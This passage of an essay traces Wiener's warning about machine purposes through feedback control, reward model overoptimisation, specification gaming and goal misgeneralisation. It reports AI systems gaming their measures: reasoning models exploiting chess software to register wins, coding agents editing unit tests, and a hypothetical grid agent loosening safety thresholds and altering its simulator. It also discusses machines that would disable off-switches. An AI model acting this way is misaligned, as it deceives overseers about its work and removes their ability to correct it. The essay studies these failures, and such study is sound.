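Wiener's next example was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and destroys the country. In his later book, Wiener added that such a machine will disregard its own side's survival unless the programmer includes it in the definition of victory.

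The objective account describes this failure well, because points in a war game are a proxy for what the country wants. Feedback helps explain why the proxy might stay wrong. Armies find out that their war games are misleading by fighting wars, and Wiener remarked that even then the rules never catch up with the facts. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and a country that lost one might not get to revise its rules.

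### Six months of bottles

The third example is much more ordinary. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. Wiener wrote that the factory may bankrupt him by making a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than the owner can sell. After 180 days he has 1.8 million surplus bottles. If he had counted his stock every week, he could have acted when the surplus was at most 70,000, even with the same factory and objective. The waste is the daily surplus multiplied by the number of days before he intervenes. He can avoid it by giving the factory a better objective, such as keeping a month's stock in the warehouse, or limit it by discovering the surplus sooner.

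The owner could have switched the factory off on any of those days, but he had no reason to. Wiener argues that "human action is a feedback action", so people need information about a machine as well as the power to stop it. He compares people without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about his body's position. The patient in the 1943 paper had the information but corrected badly.

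Someone can also have the information but no way to stop the machine. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water. He can see the water rising but does not know the spell to stop the broom. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

### The condition in Wiener's warning

Wiener's most quoted sentence follows the factory and several stories about wishes. It concerns a machine that people "cannot efficiently interfere" with after they start it. What the machine does is "so fast and irrevocable" that it is over before they have the information they would need to step in. If we use such a machine, he writes, we must make certain that the "purpose put into the machine" is what we really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

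The best-known warning of the objective account therefore began as a claim about failed feedback. The purpose has to be right at the start because nobody can correct it later. Likewise, in the bottle example, an owner who cannot shorten the delay has to make sure there is no surplus.

This reading needs some qualification. Just before the famous sentence, Wiener writes that if two agencies foreign to each other work together and communicate incompletely about their purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. He does not make this depend on speed, so he evidently thought a wrong purpose was a fault in itself. But immediately afterwards he names the difference in speed between people and machines as one of the chief causes of danger.

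Wiener is more explicit in his later book. He explains that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected. "The feedback goes through us", and we can turn back. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has reached its goal, its designer has to foresee every step. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

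Wiener thought fail-safe devices could only partly replace this kind of supervision. An engineer who knows that a pump may break can arrange for it to empty itself instead of exploding. But the engineer has to recognise the danger first, and the bottle factory's owner never thought of the danger he faced.

The word "irrevocable" covers mistakes that people notice promptly but cannot undo. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The parents wish the son back, and when a ghost knocks at the door they wish it away. They learn the result of each wish promptly, and the third wish cancels the second, but nothing restores the son. Russell, in *If We Succeed*, remarks that our third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two, but that wish works only if the genie's actions are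 reversible.

### What a late reading does to a correction

The owner in Wiener's example makes no correction for six months. Someone who corrects constantly but from old information has a different problem, because late corrections cause swings, as they did in the thermostat. Wiener's article gives no formula for these swings, but the thermostat's rule shows how strong a correction can be before they grow.

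Suppose the room is 3 degrees too cold and the heater, which can also cool, has a gain of 1.2, meaning it corrects by 1.2 times the error it reads. If each reading is current, the room overshoots slightly and settles. If each reading is one step old, the heater does nothing at first, because the previous reading showed no error. It then keeps correcting errors that have already changed.

| Step | Error with a current reading | Error with a reading one step old |
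|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −4.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −3.48 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 5.74 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 3.86 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −3.02 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −7.66 |

Both columns use the same set point, heater and gain. With the old readings, the largest error in each swing grows from 3 degrees to 4.2, 5.7 and then 7.7.

If the readings are d steps old, the error shrinks to zero only when the gain is positive and less than 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))), with the angle in radians. This upper limit is 2 for a current reading, 1 for a delay of one step and about 0.62 for a delay of two.

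The formula comes from finding the gain at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose the error follows a steady wave that advances by an angle θ at each step. The differences between successive errors then form a wave 2 sin(θ/2) times as high. The heater's correction, which is the gain times an earlier error, produces these differences, so the gain must equal 2 sin(θ/2). The correction must also match the differences in timing. The slowest wave for which it does has θ = π/(2d + 1), which gives the limit above. A full cycle of this wave takes 2(2d + 1) steps. For a delay of one step that is six, as in the cycle 3, 3, 0, −3, −3, 0 from the earlier example with a gain of 1.

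The same limit would apply to a more attentive factory owner. Suppose he adjusts production every month to remove a fixed fraction of his surplus stock, but his figures are six months old. The limit for a delay of six steps is 0.24, so if he tries to remove more than about a quarter of the reported surplus each month, his stock will swing between glut and shortage by growing amounts. To avoid these swings, he has to make smaller corrections, so a surplus takes longer to clear.

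In the formula, d is the delay measured in the machine's steps, not seconds. If a reading takes one second to arrive, a heater that acts once a second has a delay of one step. A heater that acts ten times a second has a delay of ten steps, and its limit falls from 1 to 0.15, even though the sensor is just as fast. An observer, human or mechanical, that is fast enough for one machine can therefore be too slow for a faster one.

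Wiener held that such trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. In his last example, the faster one is an individual scientist working within the development of science, where 50 years are like a day in a person's life. The scientist can only partly judge whether the work serves the ends he or she cares about.

### How later writers quote the warning

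Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. The bottle factory fits this description because it does what its owner told it to do, though he finds out too late what his instruction led to.

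Samuel's reply has more force against another part of Wiener's article, which compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters. Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done.

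AI researchers later adopted Wiener's famous sentence as a statement of the objective account's central problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with it, keeping the words about a machine with which we "cannot interfere" but leaving out the explanation about speed and missing data. The paper presents the sentence as an early account of what happens when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective. Russell, a co-author, used the same shortened version in slides for a January conference (Russell, 2017).

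The condition then disappeared from some of his talks. *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017) quotes only the part about the purpose and then turns to King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. The slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) do the same. A talk has little room for a long sentence, so these omissions do not show that he misunderstood the condition.

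Writers who quote the whole sentence do not always stress feedback, either. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) includes the full condition but introduces the passage as a description of the value alignment problem, which is how to match a machine's values to human ones. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), which concerns AI in education, keeps nearly all of the condition. It connects the sentence with Wiener's remark that a car may hit a wall before its driver can react, and calls his caution "largely disregarded".

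The condition about speed matters less if Russell is right that a capable machine will defend a fixed objective. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he expects a superintelligent machine to disable its off-switch. If so, people cannot interfere with any sufficiently capable machine that has a fixed objective, however slowly it acts, and Wiener's condition always holds for such machines. A weekly stock count would have saved the owner of Wiener's factory because the factory would stop as soon as he told it to, but it would not help anyone whose machine had disabled the switch.

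Russell's remedy is nevertheless a form of feedback. He writes that making the machine uncertain about human values "sidesteps Wiener's problem". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says the main difference from the standard model is that information about preferences flows from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is working. This information can also arrive late, for example if a machine acts a thousand times before someone's objection reaches it.

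## A reward model optimised too far

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that the AI company OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

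Researchers call this *specification gaming*, meaning that a system does well on the objective its designers wrote without doing what they wanted. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) traced the circling to a *shaping reward*, which rewards an agent for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. A shaping reward can change which behaviour scores best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that it adds points when some quantity rises and subtracts them when the quantity falls back. If CoastRunners gave a point for every metre forward along the course and took one away for every metre back, a full circle would add nothing to the score. The game instead gives points for hitting targets that reappear, so the boat scores again each time it circles.

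The agent steered well, adjusting its timing to the targets in closed loop. But no signal it received in training depended on whether the boat was racing, so in that respect it ran in open loop. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The following year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to supply that feedback. People can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot even if nobody can write a reward function for one. But they cannot judge every movement, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, a *reward model*, to predict people's judgements, and the agent learned from the predictions.

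The method has four steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict the person's choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to raise the predicted score.

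The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If clip A has a total score of a and clip B a total of b, the probability that a person prefers A is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. The formula can also be used to infer scores from choices, so if people choose A 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95 per cent.

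With 700 comparisons, the method performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the agent never saw the tasks' real rewards. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

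Developers later used the method to train language models, and often added a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. If a model now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 20, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. Training maximises the reward model's score minus some multiple of the divergence.

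### How the gold score peaks and falls

A reward model is a proxy for the people whose choices it predicts. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". AI researchers had often seen this happen to reward models but had not measured it carefully, because reliable measurement takes very many human judgements.

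In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a model in place of people. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's gold score, which the optimisation never used.

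The experiments used two methods to optimise for the proxy score. Best-of-n sampling has the language model write n answers and selects the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher on the proxy. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

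- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives the middle column below. The right-hand column assumes for simplicity that the proxy score equals d. In the experiments, the proxy score rose roughly linearly at larger distances, but Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted it well.

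| Distance d | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The gold score peaks at d = 5. By d = 10 the answers are no better than before optimisation, although the proxy score has doubled since d = 5.

The constants here are invented, and real best-of-n sampling reaches much smaller values of d. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, give a d of about 3.2. A d of 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers. The formula is well supported within the range they tested, because they chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

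The gold score held up better with larger proxy models and with more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had thought a more capable model might exploit the proxy sooner.

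Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow the same bell curve centred on zero. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 8 has an expected gold score of 4. The proxy score is twice the expected gold score, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

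Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the proxy may score length itself. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any of the examples, and at some point extra length makes them worse. In other OpenAI experiments, optimised models had written very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

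The experiment's obvious weakness is that the gold standard was another reward model. It may share some of the proxies' mistakes, and those would not show up as a gap. The gap also excludes any difference between what people choose and what they really want. Both omissions make the measured problem look smaller than the real one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The paper used judgements by the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

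### A thermometer that reads two degrees low

On the objective account, the language model did what training rewarded, and the reward left something out. On the feedback account, the fault was in the sensor. A reward model is like the thermometer in a thermostat because it measures the result that determines the next correction. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were inaccurate sensors, and they stayed fixed while training changed the policy, so they could not become more accurate.

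Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a thermometer that reads two degrees low. The heater runs until the thermometer shows 20, when the room is actually at 22. Integral control, which corrected the shortfall caused by an open window, would hold the reading at exactly 20 and the room at exactly 22. Checking the thermometer more often or averaging a hundred readings doesn't help, because every reading is two degrees low. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the same distinction between noise and bias in reward learning, where most methods allow for a noisy reward but a biased one is a harder problem.

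The thermometer is a mild case because its error stays the same. The gap between proxy and gold grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the table above, the gap is 0.1d², which is 0.4 at d = 2, 2.5 at d = 5 and 10 at d = 10. A heater also doesn't steer towards conditions where its thermometer is wrong, whereas an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring answers will pick many whose scores are too high. The objective account explains this part of the failure better, since maximising the proxy makes the error grow. The feedback account explains why the growth went unchecked, and it suggests a remedy other than writing a perfect reward.

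### What fresh comparisons correct

That remedy is to recalibrate the sensor while the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues tested it by training an agent without it, using only comparisons collected at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A program answered each comparison using the game's real score, so human error did not cause this behaviour. The early clips came from an agent that played differently, so a reward model trained only on them captured only part of the real reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, not just before it.

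Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) to the gold score. Together, the rounds add d(α − β ln d + β ln k), which is βd ln k more than a single round of distance d would add.

If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score in a single round peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and falls back to zero at about 7.4. Covering the same distance of 7.4 in two rounds gives a gold score of about 2.6, and in four rounds about 5.1. Gao and colleagues derived this gain rather than measuring it. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and they expected the formula to fail for very short rounds.

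Fresh comparisons correct the reward model's errors about what people choose, but not errors in the choices themselves. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People gave feedback during training, but they judged what the camera showed them. A second camera at the side would have exposed the trick, but more comparisons through the first would have rewarded it more reliably.

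### Chess engines and unit tests

Specification gaming has persisted as models have improved. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues instructed language models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win once they inferred that they could not beat the engine legally.

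The boat learned its trick over many practice runs, but the chess models found theirs while carrying out an instruction. They also used feedback to find it, since the state of the game led them to give up on legal play. After every move they received information about the board, but not about whether the user would accept such a win. The models could hardly complete the task honestly, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often they cheat when they don't need to.

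Coding agents have a similar incentive because developers often score them with unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) refers to reports of agents that modified the tests to improve their results. It cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that measures how readily language models exploit test cases.

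An agent that edits its tests interferes with its scoring, whereas the boat only exploited what the scoring counted. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the term *wireheading* for interference with the measurement itself. A thermostat with an arm could do this in a cold room by holding a lit match to its thermometer. The error it measures would fall to zero while the room stayed cold. A more accurate thermometer would not help, because the match would warm that one too. The owner would have to put the thermometer out of the arm's reach.

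### Whether anyone can find the peak in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know beforehand at what point optimising a proxy stops helping and starts doing harm, so a developer cannot plan to stop there. They draw on mathematical work about how often the discrepancy between a proxy and the real goal is extremely large. If very large discrepancies are rarer than very good results, the highest proxy scores mostly come from good results, and optimising the proxy stays useful. If they are more common, the highest scores mostly come from large discrepancies, and further optimisation achieves nothing or, in the worst case, makes the real result worse without limit.

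Mathematicians have proved these results only for particular families of probability distributions. To know which case applies, a developer would need a formula for the real goal, which would make the proxy unnecessary. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should set a limit on optimisation in advance and leave a safety margin.

A developer who can detect the peak as training passes it does not have to find it in advance. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score start to fall because they kept measuring it. Someone training a real system could collect human judgements at intervals, keep them out of the training, and stop when they become less favourable. This costs money, and the estimates are noisy. It also works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones and a small overshoot does no lasting harm. Maier and colleagues expect strongly optimised systems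 to resist correction, in which case noticing the peak late would not help. Their argument for setting a limit beforehand is strongest for such systems.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Their agent knows its environment completely and fully maximises its proxy objective. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an agent with no knowledge, acting blindly, could have reached. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage.

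Their main theorem sets a minimum number of bits that the proxy must contain about what the designer wants. Let s be the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. Let b be a number slightly above the average real score that a capable agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. Let p be the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The proxy needs at least D/p bits, where D = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

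If s is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiment could supply at most 100,000 bits. D is divided by p because the agent may be unable to bring about a single safe outcome chosen in advance, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the list has to contain about a billion.

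The theorem assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one kitchen fire is bad would reveal nothing about the next. People and reward models generalise better than that, and Marklund and colleagues offer another theorem for the case where outcomes fall into groups whose members have the same score. They argue that the minimum may still be enormous, because reaching any outcome in a group may be about as hard as reaching a particular one. But if even one group is so broad that a capable agent could reach it half the time, p is 0.5 and the minimum in the example drops below 5 bits. The result depends heavily on whether outcomes fall into a few broad kinds, and that cannot be determined from the mathematics.

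Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent raises its score by loosening the thresholds, which reduces power cuts but disables the grid's own negative feedback. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

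They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will beat the blind agent, provided that the best blind policies are not all equally good in practice. In the proof, a KL penalty discourages the agent from moving away from those blind policies, much like the penalty developers use for language models. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but not how to find it.

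All three theorems assume that the designer fixes the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. Wiener's warning assumes a similar condition, that nobody can efficiently interfere with the machine once it has started. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it keeps updating its objective, because the designer could respond to its behaviour and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave the question of when such updating prevents catastrophe to future work.

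### Closed specifications

The philosopher Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the fixing of the objective the centre of his argument. He holds that three old problems combine to defeat any fixed statement of human values, whether someone writes it down or a reward model learns it:

- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Someone may pick an answer out of conviction, on a whim or by mistake, and the record looks the same.
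- Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale on which to weigh them, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued.
- A capable system changes the world in ways that alter what words such as "honesty" mean, so a description written beforehand stops fitting.

Preference training illustrates the problem with a common scale. Suppose 73 per cent of labellers prefer answer A to answer B because they weigh frankness against kindness differently from the rest. The Bradley–Terry model records this as a score gap of 1, just as it would if everyone agreed that A was slightly better but sometimes misclicked. A policy that maximises the score always gives answer A, so the other 27 per cent never get the answer they wanted.

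According to Spizzirri, a specification becomes a trap when it "ceases to update from the process it governs". He regards regular retraining as only a partial escape, since each new reward model is a "fresher dead snapshot" that the system again treats as a fixed target. In his view, Stuart Russell's proposed machine, which stays uncertain about what people want, does not escape the trap either, because its design is still based on the assumption that people have a utility function for it to discover.

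Spizzirri's argument is not a proof, and he concedes that somebody may yet devise a fixed specification that avoids all three problems. He also seems to dismiss retraining too quickly. A digital thermostat that reads its thermometer once a minute acts on a fixed reading between measurements, and it works well because a room's temperature changes little in a minute. Gao and colleagues' formula likewise predicts a higher gold score with each extra round. How often the specification updates may therefore matter a lot, provided each update brings in accurate information.

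Spizzirri's stronger point concerns updates that don't correct the error. He imagines an AI system trained to be transparent, in the sense of explaining its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. People who rate the explanations for clarity will keep approving of them. More ratings won't fix this, just as more readings won't fix a thermometer that reads two degrees low, so people need to measure something different. Spizzirri wants systems that can revise the concepts they use to interpret values, through continuing contact with people and with the consequences of their actions. He admits that such a system might drift towards bad values or be manipulated. He thinks ordinary closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

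As evidence that the danger is real, he cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in which models with access to tools pursued misaligned objectives. The result is consistent with his account, but also with most other accounts of misalignment, because the study did not compare systems whose specifications kept updating with those whose specifications had stopped updating.

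### Is preference training a kind of regulation?

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* calls the reward model's control of the policy "second-order regulation". A second-order regulator acts on another regulator, rather than on its surroundings as an ordinary regulator does. It uses the record of the other regulator's performance to determine how that regulator should behave.

The description fits how the training is set up. It also suggests working on the reward model before enlarging the policy. Gao and colleagues' results support this. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, while a larger policy gained less from optimisation and over-optimised about as much.

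But the paper's own formula for feedback, u = K(r − y), does not fit a reward model. It is the thermostat's rule, which corrects in proportion to the difference between a reference value r and a measured value y. The reward model supplies a measured value, but preference training has no reference value for the score, so the score is maximised and is not a controlled variable. A thermostat lets an overheated room cool back to its setting, but if a lucky change in the policy raises its score from 5 to 6, training keeps the change and continues to push the score up.

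The KL penalty is much closer to a regulator, because it pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and pulls harder the further the policy has moved. In the worked example, the proxy score is d and the KL divergence is d². With a penalty of 0.1 times the divergence, training maximises d − 0.1d² and stops at d = 5, where the gold score peaks. With a penalty of 0.05 times the divergence, it stops at d = 10, where the gold score has fallen back to zero. The penalty holds the policy at a set distance, but somebody has to choose that distance, and the proxy score doesn't show which distance is best. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

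## The CoinRun agent

The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because its reward measured the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

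The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah's proposed term for when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. An agent that falls into a pit shows a failure of capability instead. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad results, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

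### How often the agent missed the coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the random-coin levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and would run past it. Someone who saw only the 59 per cent figure might have concluded that it was moderately good at collecting coins.

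Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents far better at going for the coin in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that variation within a small area can be enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

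Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the levels makes a surprisingly large difference, given how little it changes the score. Suppose an agent that only runs right always gets the coin in the ordinary levels and gets it by accident in 55 per cent of the random ones. It averages 9.91 points, while a perfect coin collector averages 10. A developer watching the average score could easily overlook that gap of 0.09 points, but it was enough to change what the agents learned.

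Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. In the test, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

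### Why a correct reward was not enough

In its simplest form, the objective account identifies a machine's goal with the objective function its designers gave it. CoinRun's reward function gives 10 points for the coin, so on this view the agent should turn back for a coin it has passed. If the agent doesn't, the reward function isn't at fault, because it correctly describes what the designers wanted.

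A small model shows what went wrong. Let c be 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let e be 1 when the end of the level is to the right. The agent moves right when ac + be is positive and left when it is negative, where a and b are weights that training adjusts. In the original training levels c and e are both 1, so the agent earns full reward whenever a + b is positive. An agent with a = 1 and b = 0 seeks the coin, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 runs to the end, but both earn the same reward in these levels. When the coin is behind the agent, the sum becomes b − a, and the agent turns back only if a is larger than b. If training includes levels with the coin on the left, the agent must also meet this condition to earn full reward.

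Without such levels, the outcome depends on which goal is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent signs of progress. They compare this with evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

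The usual repair to the objective account separates the objective that the designers specified from the one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues call these the *intended objective* and the *behavioural objective*. If the CoinRun agent's behavioural objective is to move right, its behaviour in the test levels again counts as successful maximisation. However, an observer can read the specified objective in the program but has to infer the learned one from the agent's behaviour. The objective account then faces the problem that Richard Taylor raised about the torpedo, which is that the same behaviour fits many goals.

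One agent may even contain two learned objectives. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward and which the training algorithm used to improve the actor. When Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from the game, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it and kept going in all 114 trials. So the critic gave the highest value to reaching the wall and the actor moved right, although the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin.

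### Turner's argument about reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner goes further than this repair in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argues that reward mainly serves to change an agent, and that there is no general reason to expect the agent to seek it. The simplest policy-learning algorithms adjust the policy to make the action it has just taken more likely. They multiply this adjustment by the reward, which the policy itself need not receive as an input.

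Turner imagines someone who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these concern rubbish and bins. Turner argues that even if the AI later finds out what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to do so. He accepts that an agent could come to seek reward for its own sake, but says people shouldn't expect this by default.

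The CoinRun agent fits Turner's argument well, since after training it ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward. But it is a weak test of what a more capable agent would do. It had no memory and saw one frame of the game at a time, so it could hardly have represented the process that scored it. Language models' training data includes a great deal about how developers train and score them, and some coding agents have edited the tests that measured their work. For such systems, Turner's argument depends on whether training has already rewarded plans that target the scoring. If it has, training can teach them to pursue their score by the same process that taught the CoinRun agent to run right.

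Stuart Russell warns that a capable machine will pursue whatever objective people write down. If Turner's argument is right, the machine may pursue something else even if people write down a perfect objective.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The psychologist William Powers had worked on a similar problem in people and animals. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) complained that cyberneticians and psychologists had described control from the viewpoint of the engineer, who cares about a machine's output. He held that a control system controls its input, or what it senses, by varying its output as much as necessary.

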